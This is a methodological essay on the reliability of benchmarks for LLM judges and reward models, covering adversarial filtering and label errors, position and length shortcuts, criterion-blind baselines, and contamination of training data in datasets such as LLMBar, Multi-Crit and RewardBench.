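LLMBar is an early example of this method among judge benchmarks. Its 100 natural items were not filtered with a model. For the 319 adversarial items, Zeng and colleagues paired an output meant to follow the instruction with one that looked more polished but didn't follow it. They produced the misleading outputs in four ways. The table also gives the accuracy of four judges with a plain prompt.

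| Subset | Source of the worse output | Items | ChatGPT (%) | LLaMA-2 (%) | PaLM2 (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Existing preference data | 100 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 93.5 |
| Neighbor | A stronger model's or a person's answer to a similar instruction | 134 | 17.9 | 19.0 | 51.1 | 64.2 |
| GPTInst | ChatGPT's answer to a variant of the instruction written by GPT-4 | 92 | 29.3 | 25.5 | 66.8 | 76.6 |
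| GPTOut | GPT-4, told to write an unhelpful answer that looks correct | 47 | 43.6 | 55.3 | 62.8 | 76.6 |
| Manual | The researchers, by hand | 46 | 37.0 | 30.4 | 62.0 | 75.0 |

Four evaluators based on ChatGPT then compared each pair in both orders, which gave eight votes per pair. Zeng and colleagues discarded a pair if a majority of its votes matched the intended label. A pair with four matching votes was kept, so a pair could pass because every evaluator always chose whichever output came first.

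At this stage, the label only recorded which output the builders expected to be better, given how they had made the pair. The instruction in one Neighbor candidate was to find the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The supposedly better output, from a small LLaMA model, was "144", and the other explained the general formula, $6s^2$. The right answer is 96, so an evaluator could reasonably prefer the formula. The candidate passed the filter, but the researchers caught the error when they checked it by hand, and they changed 144 to 96.

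GPTOut was probably even more prone to this problem. Zeng and colleagues report that when they asked GPT-4 for a subtly unhelpful answer, it usually wrote either a correct one or an obviously bad one. ChatGPT could reject most of the obviously bad answers, so the filter would have removed those pairs. When GPT-4's answer was correct, ChatGPT had little basis for preferring the other output, so many of these pairs would have reached the manual check.

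### Penalties and advantages for the models involved

ChatGPT's low scores on the adversarial items are partly a result of the filter. Every candidate that survived it had at most four correct votes out of eight, so the filtering evaluators could average no more than 50% on the set before the repairs. A score below chance is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT generally does worse than guessing on polished but unhelpful answers.

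The estimated effect of the filter on ChatGPT's score depends on which model it is compared with. ChatGPT, LLaMA-2 and PaLM2 scored within five points of one another on the natural items. Over the four adversarial subsets, ChatGPT averaged 32.0%, LLaMA-2 32.6% and PaLM2 60.7%. The filter lowered ChatGPT's score by less than one point if ChatGPT would otherwise have performed like LLaMA-2, but by nearly 30 points if it would have performed like PaLM2. A reward model trained on human preferences scored only 38.0%, so the polished outputs can mislead judges that had no part in the filtering. ChatGPT also wrote the worse outputs in GPTInst and some of those in Neighbor, so any preference for its own writing would have lowered its score.

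Zeng and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may have an unfair advantage on GPTOut, where it wrote the worse outputs. It might recognise the tricks it used, although self-preference would make it more likely to choose the wrong output. The scores show no clear advantage. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 led PaLM2 by 14 points on GPTOut and by 10 to 13 on the other adversarial subsets. With the most elaborate prompt, it led by 8.5 points on GPTOut and by 12 to 16 on the others. GPTOut has only 47 items, so a moderate effect in either direction could go unnoticed.

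### Filtering before the labels exist

For Multi-Crit's difficulty filter, by contrast, Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare the overall quality of each pair of responses, and dropped the pairs on which all three agreed. Together with filters for length and correctness, this reduced 3,538 pairs to 707. Human annotators compared the responses on individual criteria only after this filtering.

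This filter runs before the items are labeled, so it can't select them for having wrong labels, but it can select pairs that are harder to label. Suppose that 80 of 100 pairs have a clearly better response, which each of three judges identifies 90% of the time, and that the judges choose at random on the other 20. If the judges err independently, they will disagree on about 22 of the clear pairs and 15 of the unclear ones. Unclear pairs would then make up 41% of the pairs selected, compared with 20% of the original set.

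The filter harms Multi-Crit's labels less than it might seem, because two responses can be equally good overall when one is more complete and the other more accurate, and annotators can label that pair confidently on each criterion. The filter does more harm when two responses are nearly the same on every criterion, because annotators must then pick a winner when there may not be one.

The three judges used for filtering were also evaluated. On open-ended tasks, one of them, GPT-4o, scored 69.6%, just below the best judge, o4-mini, at 69.7%. On reasoning tasks, the three scored 69% to 70%, the lowest of the seven proprietary models, while o4-mini scored 80.9%. The filter may have contributed to that gap by removing pairs that all three judged correctly. But the other four models include stronger reasoners, which would probably have scored higher anyway, and GPT-4o's result on open-ended tasks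 makes it unlikely that the filter greatly lowered the three judges' scores in general.

### RubricBench's selection by surface appeal

Zhang and colleagues took RubricBench's labelled pairs from HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2, and kept a pair if it met at least one of three conditions:

- The instruction contained several explicit or implied requirements.
- The rejected response looked better on the surface, because it was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted, or more confident or professional in tone.
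- Judge models made two or more distinct reasoning errors when they evaluated the pair.

The condition on surface appeal depends on the label, so it can concentrate errors even when no model is used to filter the pairs. If someone mistakenly marked the worse of two responses as preferred, the better one becomes the "rejected" response, and it will often be longer and better formatted. Suppose the better response also looks better in 70% of pairs. The condition then keeps 70% of mislabelled pairs and 30% of correctly labelled ones, which raises a 10% error rate to about 21%. The condition on the instruction does not use the label and has no such direct effect, so the overall increase depends on how many pairs were selected under each condition.

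The quality control that Zhang and colleagues describe covers the rubrics. Two annotators independently wrote versions of each rubric, and a senior reviewer merged them. The rubrics were then checked for contradictions and redundant items. None of these steps involved relabelling the preferences.

Without a rubric, seven judges matched between 38.8% and 57.3% of the labels. The selection was meant to produce low scores, but wrong labels would also lower them. With the human-written rubrics, the best judge matched 85.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to ambiguous preferences and to judges that fail to apply the rubric properly. Wrong labels could also explain some of it.

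The best evidence offered on this point is that human evaluators using the human-written rubrics matched the stored label on 92% of 100 randomly chosen pairs. The rubric writers worked from the instructions alone, so the match isn't circular. With only 100 pairs, the true mismatch rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, and it includes mismatches caused by evaluators' mistakes and by rubrics that omit something important. The labels are therefore probably more accurate than a pessimistic calculation would suggest, although an error rate of several percent remains possible.

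### Whether manual review removes the excess

Builders can reasonably reply that filtering is only a first step and that careful review afterwards removes the bad labels. In the example of 1,000 candidates, the filter helps with that review by gathering 25.5 of the 30 wrong labels into 171 items, so a reviewer can find most of the errors by reading about a sixth of the pool.

The final error rate then depends on how many wrong labels the reviewers catch. They must remove 82% of them just to bring the error rate back to the original 3%. If they catch 90%, it falls to 1.7%. If they miss 37%, the rate estimated earlier for RABench's human checkers, the final error rate is about 6%.

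The evidence for LLMBar is encouraging. In the agreement check, two annotators agreed at least as often on the adversarial items as on the natural ones, unlike the annotators of Phang and colleagues' filtered examples. With its best prompts, GPT-4 also matched 89.7% of the GPTInst labels. It could match a wrong label only by making a mistake, so unless it repeated the builders' errors, no more than about 10% of those labels can be wrong. This rules out a very poor review but doesn't show that the error rate returned to its level before filtering.

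To test directly whether the review removed the excess label errors, new annotators could label a random sample of the finished benchmark and another of the unfiltered candidates, without seeing the stored labels or the filter's verdicts. If they contradicted the stored labels no more often in the finished benchmark than in the candidates, the review would have removed the excess. Builders could also publish how many items they discarded or repaired after filtering, and why. A large number would confirm that the filter had let many bad labels through, and a very small one would raise doubts about the review.

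Rechecking only the items that a strong judge fails takes less work, but it can favour that judge. Ansari and colleagues chose which questions to audit in Humanity's Last Exam based on GPT-5.6-Sol's failures. Before the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 47.0%. On the questions that remained, GPT-5.6-Sol led by 78.7% to 75.7%. The lead may reflect real ability or the change of question set, but removing faulty questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed, while keeping those that only Claude Fable 5 failed, would also produce a lead. The audit in *From Small to Large* reduced this risk by covering questions on which the leading models disagreed as well as those that every model missed. It also included 60 random questions that every model had answered correctly, without telling the reviewer which group a question came from.

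## Position, length and general quality as shortcuts to the label

A judge may be able to guess the correct labels even after a review has removed every wrong one. If the gold response usually comes first, or is usually longer or better written than the other, a judge can score well without applying the criterion.

This takes a fault in the judge and a matching fault in the benchmark. A judge has a bias if it favours longer responses whatever the criterion. A benchmark has a confound if the longer response is usually the gold one. Suppose a judge applies the criterion correctly to a share $k$ of the items and, on the rest, picks the longer response with probability $b$. If the longer response is gold in a share $g$ of the items, the judge's expected score is

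$$S = k + (1-k)\left[\frac{1}{2} + \frac{(2g-1)(2b-1)}{2}\right].$$

The second fraction is zero if the judge has no bias ($b = \tfrac12$) or the benchmark has no confound ($g = \tfrac12$). A judge that applies the criterion to 60% of items and picks the longer response in 90% of the rest scores 80% on a balanced benchmark, about 90% if the longer response is gold in 80% of items, and about 70% if it is gold in only 20%. An unbiased judge with the same skill scores 80% on all three. A strong bias can also override verdicts the judge would otherwise get right, so real differences may be larger.

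RM-Bench shows the effect in real reward models. Wang and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward scored 92.5% when the correct answer had the more elaborate style, 76.4% when the styles matched, and 43.1% when the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style. Their own criterion-following reward model scored 85.5%, 84.9% and 80.5%. Testing only the first kind of pair would put the Nemotron model seven points ahead.

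### Swapping the order

Position is the easiest shortcut to control for, because a tester can show every pair twice, swapping the responses the second time. Single-order scoring uses only one order of each pair. Averaged scoring takes the mean accuracy over both orders. Both-order scoring gives credit only if the judge picks the gold response both times.

| Judge | Gold first (%) | Gold second (%) | Averaged (%) | Both orders (%) |
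|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first response | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Flips a coin for each presentation | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Guesses once per pair and keeps to that response | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| RewardAnything-8B on JudgeBench | 77.1 | 65.1 | 71.1 | 62.6 |

If a benchmark always showed the gold response first, a judge that always picked the first response would get a perfect score without reading either one. Randomising the order removes this advantage on average, so a score from showing each pair in one random order estimates the score averaged over both orders, but with more noise.

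The third row of the table applies to the other shortcuts. A judge that always picks the longer response picks the same one after the swap, so both-order scoring doesn't penalise it. This also means that guessing can score anywhere from 0% to 50% under this rule, depending on how the judge guesses.

The last row repeats the JudgeBench results from Wang and colleagues. Those results also show that RewardAnything judged 14.5% of pairs correctly only when the gold response came first, and 2.5% only when it came second. Its verdict therefore changed with the order on 17% of pairs, and on about six in seven of those it picked whichever response came first.

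Zeng and colleagues chose averaged scoring for LLMBar and separately reported positional agreement, the share of items on which the judge kept its verdict after the swap. An inconsistent judge is right exactly once in two presentations, so the both-order score follows from the two published numbers:

$$\text{both orders} = \text{averaged} - \frac{1 - \text{agreement}}{2}.$$

Here is the result for GPT-4 with five prompts on the adversarial items.

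| Prompt | Averaged (%) | Agreement (%) | Both orders, calculated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73.1 | 89.0 | 67.6 |
| Rules, then reasoning before the verdict | 76.6 | 87.6 | 70.4 |
| Rules and a debate between several judges | 78.9 | 83.0 | 70.4 |
| Rules, self-written metrics and a self-written answer | 82.8 | 88.2 | 76.9 |
| Rules, reasoning in both orders, then a final decision | 80.3 | 96.8 | 78.7 |

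The best prompt depends on the scoring rule. GPT-4 has the highest averaged accuracy when it writes its own metrics and reference answer, but the prompt that has it reconcile its two verdicts scores higher under both-order scoring. The averaged score is the relevant one for a developer who will ask for one verdict per pair, in random order, because it estimates how often that verdict will be right. A developer who plans to ask twice and discard contradictory verdicts needs the both-order score and the agreement rate.

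An averaged score can reveal little about a judge whose verdicts change with the order of the answers. In an extreme case, Falcon-180B, an open model that Zeng and colleagues left out of their main results, gave the same verdict in both orders on only 12% of items when it reasoned before answering. By the formula above, its averaged accuracy had to fall between 44% and 56%, regardless of its ability to interpret the instructions.

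PrincipleBench uses both-order scoring for judges that compare pairs. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem in their own models by having them read one response at a time. The model sees the prompt, the response and the principle, and must answer whether the response satisfies the principle. Its score is

$$s = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}),$$

and the response with the higher score wins. The other response isn't in view, so its position can't matter.

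Yu and colleagues argue, however, that scoring responses separately overlooks relative differences between them. A judge may well give two fairly concise answers almost the same score when a direct comparison would show which is shorter. Separate scoring also makes the PrincipleBench results harder to interpret, because a judge that scores responses at random gets 50%, while one that chooses at random in every comparison gets 25%. Part of the gap between the two kinds of judge therefore comes from the scoring rule.

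Position doesn't explain the whole gap. Wang and colleagues also trained a model that reasons before answering yes or no about one response at a time. It scored 83.8%, while the four reward models that answer without reasoning all scored at least 87.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers train reasoning models mainly on tasks with correct answers, so these models look for errors of logic and pay less attention to repetition or clarity. If so, the model was applying its own standard of quality instead of the stated principle, and swapping the order of the responses wouldn't reveal that.

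### Length limits and length baselines

For Multi-Crit, Xiong and colleagues discarded pairs with very different lengths and mostly kept those with a ratio between 0.7 and 1.4. The median response has 164 words, and it could still be paired with one of 230. Two of the six full examples that they publish are exceptions to the rule, because the longer response has more than 1.6 times as many words as the shorter one.

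Limiting the length ratio makes length harder to notice, but the better response can still be consistently longer or shorter. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) uses a much stricter limit. The two responses in each test pair cover different numbers of checklist items, and the longer one is never more than 1.073 times as long as the other. But at the largest difference in quality, the better response is four words shorter in all ten tasks, so always picking the shorter response would give the right answer every time. The paper notes that length and quality are not independent in its design. The practical risk is small because few judges would react to four words, but the same pattern would matter much more with a ratio of 1.4.

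Some criteria make it impossible to balance length between the preferred and rejected responses. Under "prefer the shorter response", the shorter response is gold by definition. A criterion that favors detail is nearly as hard to balance because extra information usually takes extra words. A benchmark builder can include pairs in which a dense short answer contains more information than a padded long one, but such pairs are unusual, and a benchmark made only of them would be odd. Multi-Crit's efficiency criterion has the same problem.

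The builder can measure how well length alone predicts the label by scoring a judge that always picks the longer response. For each criterion, the score is the share of items on which the longer response is gold, with items of equal length counted as half. If the score is well below 50%, the shortcut is to pick the shorter response.

Each criterion must have its own baseline. A word count of the six published Multi-Crit examples, which have 23 labels in total, shows why.

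| Criterion | Labels | Longer response is gold |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3 | 3 |
| Clarity | 2 | 2 |
| Reflection and exploration | 3 | 2 |
| Visual grounding | 5 | 3 |
| Factuality, or no hallucination | 5 | 1 |
| Creativity | 1 | 0 |
| Logical coherence | 1 | 0 |
| Conciseness and efficiency | 3 | 0 |
| All criteria | 23 | 11 |

A rule that picks the longer response for the first four criteria and the shorter one for the rest gets 19 of 23 labels right (83%), using only the name of the criterion and a word count. Always picking the longer response gets 11 right (48%), so the benchmark looks well balanced when length is checked across all criteria together. The 83% is too high as an estimate for the whole benchmark, because the rule was fitted to the same labels it was tested on and the examples were chosen to show conflicts. Repeating the count on all 1,425 judgments would take a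 few minutes and show how well the rule works across the benchmark.

In some of Multi-Crit's results, a judge seems to use length as a shortcut. LLaVA-Critic is a version of LLaVA-OneVision trained on overall preferences. On open-ended tasks, the training raised its accuracy on completeness from 53.2% to 56.9% but lowered its accuracy on factuality from 43.1% to 29.8%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the trained judge must have relied on something that tends to favor the answer labeled less factual. A preference for fuller answers would have this effect, since a longer description of an image has more room for mistakes. The cause could also be a preference for vivid detail, and the scores are consistent with both.

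A high length baseline doesn't prove that the labels are wrong or that judges are biased. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that all six judges it tested gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question, with a median rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74. But across writers, a group of answer sheets averaging about 230 characters per answer had almost the same mean score (0.875) as a group averaging about 520 (0.868). The paper's explanation is that an answer that covers more of the rubric is usually both longer and better, while a wordier style alone doesn't raise the score. The test is small, with six answer sheets from two model families, but it shows that a judge can prefer longer answers for a legitimate reason. A benchmark builder who deleted every item on which the longer answer wins would delete many fair ones.

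Selecting pairs of similar length after the responses have been generated can also leave too little data. *MeditronFO* (2026) compares medical language models with the original models they were trained from. For four of the medical models, answers were typically 2.4 to 3.9 times as long as the original model's. Only 6 to 50 questions per model had answers of similar length, and even 50 pairs give a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

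Other builders choose pairs in which the longer response is the worse one. *BiasReducer* (2026) searched human votes on chatbot answers for pairs in which one response was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, and kept those in which people preferred the shorter response. Such pairs are good for exposing a judge that is biased toward long answers. As a general benchmark, they would be as easy to exploit as pairs in which the longer response is always better, because a judge that always picks the shorter response scores 100%.

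RM-Bench's full design is safer because it pairs every style of correct answer with every style of incorrect one. A judge that looks only at style is right when the correct answer has the style it prefers, wrong when the incorrect answer does, and guesses when the styles match, so it averages 50%. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) uses part of this design to test rubrics that models write for themselves, keeping the correct answer concise and changing only the style of the incorrect one. Accuracy generally fell when the incorrect answer became longer or gained formatting, most sharply on chat and safety prompts. Harder facts can't explain the drop, because the correct answer stayed the same.

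The total length of a pair can also affect judges' accuracy, and a limit on the ratio between the two lengths doesn't control for it. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four judges on six datasets and found no common pattern. As outputs grew longer, accuracy generally fell on three datasets, peaked at moderate lengths on another, and rose for some judges on a fifth. A benchmark builder therefore can't assume that a length effect found on one benchmark will hold on another.

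Where a benchmark stores scores instead of preferences, an even simpler baseline is to give every response the most frequent score for the attribute in question. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares judges with this "no-read" rule. On HelpSteer2, the language-model judges did worse than the rule. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because the researchers took the most frequent scores from the test data. But without this baseline, readers could easily have taken the judges' accuracy as evidence of skill.

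### Answering without the criterion

General quality is a harder shortcut to measure than length because a script can't count it. The usual method is a criterion-blind baseline, which is the score of a judge that is not given the criterion. Conventional reward models suit this role well because they learn a single overall standard from human preferences.

On PrincipleBench, a conventional reward model that Wang and colleagues trained scored 89.5% and their criterion-following model scored 91.6%, a difference of ten items out of 487. Only one set of item counts fits the published percentages for each principle and adds up to 487, so the ten-item difference can be broken down by principle.

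| Principle | Items | Right without the principle | Right with the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 32 | 27 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 94 | 86 | 84 |
| Relevance | 59 | 53 | 56 |
| No repetition | 39 | 35 | 39 |
| Response in the right language | 24 | 20 | 21 |
| Essential information | 89 | 79 | 82 |
| Prompt requirements met | 150 | 136 | 135 |
| Total | 487 | 436 | 446 |

On accuracy and prompt requirements, which make up half the benchmark, the criterion-following model did slightly worse than the other model. Its clearest gain was on repetition, where it got four more of the 39 items right. Chance could explain the overall difference. If the two models disagreed on 50 items, for example, the criterion-following model would have been right on 30 and the other on 20, and 50 coin flips fairly often split at least that unevenly.

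This happens because the principles concern defects, such as errors, repetition, missing information and ignored requirements, and a response with a defect is usually worse by any standard. If one answer about the twisted ankle repeats the advice about ice three times and the other gives it once, the second is better under "avoidance of repetition", but almost anyone would choose it without being told the principle. PrincipleBench's unanimity rule strengthens this tendency, because the defects that all three annotators notice are mostly obvious.

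The informative items are those in which the response without the defect is worse overall, as when the answer that avoids repetition also recommends a heat pad. The conventional reward model missed 51 items, so knowing the principle could have raised its score on at most those 51. Some of them may have wrong labels or may just be difficult.

None of this makes PrincipleBench's labels less valid. Wang and colleagues wanted to test qualities that correctness benchmarks neglect, and the benchmark does distinguish between judges, with scores from 67.2% to 91.6%. But much of that range reflects how well a judge recognises a good response and how consistent its verdicts are when the responses are reordered, so a score of 90% gives little evidence that a judge would follow a principle that conflicted with its own preferences.

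RABench leaves judges more room to improve their scores by using the criterion. The three conventional reward models in its results scored between 63% and 71%. Yu and colleagues gave these models the principle on RM-Bench but don't state whether they did so on RABench. A model trained without written principles would probably make little use of one anyway. They also provide a cleaner baseline, a version of RewardAnything trained and tested without principles.

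| Prompts | Without principles (%) | With principles (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 57.5 | 81.9 | 24.4 |
| Mathematics | 68.2 | 79.6 | 11.4 |
| Chat | 71.4 | 81.6 | 10.2 |
| Safety | 75.6 | 84.4 | 8.8 |
| Overall | 67.4 | 81.9 | 14.5 |

Giving the judge the principles raised its score on RABench by 14.5 points, about seven times the difference on PrincipleBench, so RABench is a better test of whether a judge uses the criterion. But the judge still scored 67.4% without the principles, well above the 50% expected from guessing, probably because models of very different ability wrote the responses. The models that Yu and colleagues list range from one with about a billion parameters to GPT-4.1. A very small model asked to write encouragingly will often do it badly and also write a poorer answer, so a judge that recognises strong writing can order many of the responses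 correctly without reading the principle.

LLMBar's adversarial items reverse this relation. A conventional reward model that Zeng and colleagues tested, trained on labels from language models, scored 68.0% on the natural items but only 17.9% on the Neighbor subset, where the worse output comes from a stronger model or a person. A judge that always chose the output this reward model rejects would therefore score 82.1% on Neighbor, above the 64.2% that GPT-4 scored with a plain prompt, but the same strategy would score only 32% on the natural items. Reporting the natural and adversarial scores side by side, as Zeng and colleagues do, guards against this shortcut, which an average over the whole benchmark would hide.

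### Pairs on which the criteria disagree

Swapping the order of the responses exposes a judge that relies on position, because the gold label stays with the same response while its position changes. Swapping the criterion exposes a judge that relies on length or general quality, because the gold label moves to the other response while the responses stay the same. RPR consists entirely of pairs whose label reverses when the criterion changes. In Multi-Crit, human annotators found such reversals in responses that nobody had written to produce them.

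Of Multi-Crit's 425 prompts, 315 have at least one conflict between criteria, and together they contain 782 conflicting pairs of criteria. The most frequent conflicts are plausible ones, between completeness and factuality, expressiveness and factuality, and exploration and efficiency. Xiong and colleagues score judges on these conflicts with the conflict matching rate, the share of conflicting pairs on which the judge gets both labels right. A judge that guesses each label independently at random gets 25% on average, as it would under both-order scoring. A judge that ignores the criterion and picks the same response both times gets 0%.

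| Judge, open-ended tasks | Average accuracy (%) | Conflicts matched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward-7B | 55.2 | 8.4 |
| R1-Reward-7B | 55.8 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o | 69.6 | 44.9 |
| o4-mini | 69.7 | 43.1 |

UnifiedReward and R1-Reward, two models trained as judges, have similar average accuracy, but UnifiedReward matched less than half as many conflicts as R1-Reward. On prompts with a conflict, UnifiedReward chose different responses for two conflicting criteria in only 16.5% of cases, so most of the time it apparently chose the same response whatever the criterion. Even the best judges matched fewer than half the conflicts.

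That 16.5% comes from trade-off sensitivity, another of Xiong and colleagues' measures. It counts a prompt as a success if the judge's verdicts differ on at least one conflicting pair, whether or not they are right. With three criteria, random verdicts would succeed 75% of the time, while the best judge on open-ended tasks reached 66.5%. A low score is good evidence that a judge ignores the criterion, but a high score may only mean that its verdicts are erratic.

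The same idea works for single responses. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, which grades answers against written rubrics, and had a small language model reverse the meaning of each rubric while the conversation and answer stayed the same. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32.2% for those by LLaMA. The paper counts every unchanged verdict as a failure, which is probably too strict. An answer that never mentions doctors fails both "advises the reader to see a doctor" and "advises the reader not to see a doctor", so a judge that rejects it twice is right. The researchers checked the reversed rubrics by hand, but unless each one was an exact negation, some of the unchanged verdicts were correct. Comparing two responses avoids this problem if annotators relabel the pair under each criterion.

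Conflicting pairs are unrepresentative, because a developer's judge will often see pairs in which one response is better on everything. Suppose the criteria conflict in 20% of pairs. A judge that is right on 70% of the conflicting pairs and 95% of the others is right 90% of the time. A judge that ignores the criterion, and is right on 50% of the conflicting pairs and 95% of the others, is right 86% of the time. The 20-point difference on conflicting pairs shrinks to four points in use. A developer therefore needs a natural sample to estimate how many bad verdicts to expect, but needs conflicting pairs if they plan to change the criterion.

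Selecting pairs on which two criteria conflict also raises the share of wrong labels, because a mistake on one criterion can make an agreeing pair look like a conflict. Suppose two criteria truly agree on 80 of 100 pairs of responses and conflict on the other 20, and each label has an independent 3% chance of being wrong. About 4.7 of the agreeing pairs will appear to conflict, as will 18.8 of the truly conflicting pairs, so about 20% of the conflicts in the benchmark will be false. The share falls to about 4% at an error rate of 0.5%, which is closer to what Multi-Crit's agreement figures imply if its annotators' mistakes are independent. A judge that applies both criteria correctly gets no credit on a false conflict.

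## Contamination of reused benchmark items

Contamination, the overlap between a benchmark's items and a judge's training data, can also let the judge get an item right by remembering the answer. A correct label remains correct, so on the ankle item, B is still the response that tells the reader when to see a doctor. But a judge that has memorised "B" earns the point without comparing the responses, so the point no longer shows that it can apply the criterion.

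### What the judge has seen before

The effect on the score depends on which parts of the item were in the training data.

If the judge has seen only the prompt, the effect is usually small and can help or hurt its accuracy. A judge trained on questions about twisted ankles may know more about sprains and spot bad advice more easily. It may also have learned someone's preference between two other answers to the same question, judged by a different standard, which could mislead it.

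If the judge was trained on the prompt with one of the responses, it may favour that response because the text is familiar. This raises the judge's score when the familiar response is the gold one and lowers it otherwise.

A judge that has seen the full pair with its label can simply repeat the label. If it remembers the labels of a share $m$ of the items and is right on a share $k$ of the rest, its expected score is

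$$S = m + (1-m)k.$$

Memorising a quarter of the items raises a judge's accuracy from 80% to 85%, and a weaker judge's from 60% to 70%. Memorisation also hides label errors. If several strong judges all contradict an item's gold label, the item is worth rechecking, but judges that have memorised a wrong label will agree with it.

Varying the criteria partly protects a benchmark against the first two kinds of exposure. In RPR, every pair appears with two criteria and opposite labels, so a judge that always picks the familiar response is right exactly half the time. LLMBar lacks this protection because its criterion never changes.

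### How LLMBar's items spread

Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar largely from public data. The natural items come from AlpacaFarm and LLMEval², which combines 15 earlier preference datasets. The instructions for the adversarial items come from Alpaca (instructions with model-written answers), OpenAssistant (conversations written by volunteers) and ShareGPT (ChatGPT conversations that users shared). Developers train chatbots on all three, so some judges' training data probably included the instructions before LLMBar existed.

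Judges may also have seen some of the responses. In the Neighbor subset, the worse output is the stored answer to a different instruction from the same dataset. A model trained on Alpaca has learned to produce some of these outputs for a different prompt. It might prefer the familiar text and get the item wrong, or recognise that the text belongs to another question and get it right. In the other adversarial subsets, the better output is sometimes the dataset's answer to the instruction, so familiarity would help.

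Zeng and colleagues then published the items with their labels. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* and included all of LLMBar in it. LLMBar's five subsets make up 419 of the 456 items in RewardBench's Chat Hard category, and the other 37 come from MT-Bench.

LLMBar makes up 14% of RewardBench's 2,985 items but determines about 23% of the overall score when that score is the plain average of the four main categories. A judge that would otherwise score 80% on LLMBar would gain about one point overall if it had memorised a quarter of the LLMBar labels. In 2024 that was roughly the gap between the top model on the leaderboard and the highest-ranked model from another developer.

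Yu and colleagues reused only RewardBench's prompts in RABench, so a judge that had memorised RewardBench would recognise the prompts but nothing else. RubricBench is more exposed to contamination because it reuses whole pairs with their preference labels. A judge trained on those pairs could match the labels without reading a rubric.

LLMBar items were still used to compare judges in 2026. Yue and colleagues report results on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, with a separate score for RewardBench's Chat Hard category, which includes LLMBar items.

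### Finding overlap by matching words

In 2024, the leading model on RewardBench was found to have been trained on prompts resembling the benchmark's. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained two reward models, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, on about 82,000 preference pairs from public datasets. The larger model was first on the leaderboard when the RewardBench team warned them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the test set.

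Those prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset for which Llama 3.1 405B was given only the opening of a chat and wrote both the user's question and the answers. The root cause of the overlap remains unclear, but the RewardBench team suspects that Llama had trained on prompts that are also in RewardBench and reproduced them. Liu and colleagues add that some of RewardBench's sources, including LLMBar, contain prompts derived from Alpaca. An Alpaca prompt could have reached RewardBench through LLMBar and Magpie Ultra through Llama, without anyone copying the benchmark.

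Liu and colleagues used the RewardBench team's script to measure the overlap. The script searches for identical runs of words, and they counted a benchmark prompt as matched if it shared more than seven consecutive words with a training prompt. These invented examples show how the method can succeed or fail.

| Benchmark prompt | Training prompt | Longest shared run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I twisted my ankle yesterday. What should I do? | I twisted my ankle yesterday. What should I do before Sunday's race? | 9 words | True match |
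| Explain in simple terms to a ten-year-old child how vaccines work. | Explain in simple terms to a ten-year-old child how volcanoes erupt. | 9 words | False match |
| I twisted my ankle yesterday. What should I do? | Yesterday I rolled my ankle. How should I treat it? | 2 words | Missed paraphrase |

They then removed the flagged pairs from Magpie Ultra, released the result as a second version, and ran the script on two other widely used preference datasets.

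| Training dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, first version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, cleaned version | 460 | 445 |
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |

The cleaning removed 92% of the flagged training prompts but reduced the number of matched benchmark prompts by only 32%. Many of the deleted prompts must have resembled the same few hundred benchmark prompts, and 460 of the 673 benchmark prompts also matched something elsewhere in the collection. Liu and colleagues consider the remaining overlap minor and probably benign, and some of it will be false matches.

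In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required a shared run of 13 words to flag a sample in a much larger dataset. Manual inspection showed that about 23% of the flagged samples were still false positives. A seven-word threshold probably produces more. The team also searched both prompts and responses for shared runs of 5 to 13 words, screened the results with a language model, and found no further contamination.

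The remaining overlap could hardly have affected RewardAnything's score. Yu and colleagues took its training prompts from the "decontaminated" Skywork data, presumably the second version. If they sampled at random, about 23 of its roughly 4,000 training examples would have a flagged prompt. Those examples also used new responses, and their principles differed from RABench's.

### Why scores rose after the cleaning

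Liu and colleagues retrained both reward models on the cleaned data, and both models' average scores rose. The scores should have fallen if the overlap had been inflating them.

| RewardBench category | 8B, original (%) | 8B, cleaned (%) | 27B, original (%) | 27B, cleaned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
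| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Average | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |

The written summary of these results, that every category except Chat improved, is true only of the smaller model. The larger model improved on Chat but lost 1.5 points on Chat Hard, which consists mostly of LLMBar items. Of the 456 Chat Hard items, the smaller model got about five more right after the cleaning, and the larger model got about seven fewer right. These changes are weak evidence of any effect on LLMBar because they are small and in opposite directions.

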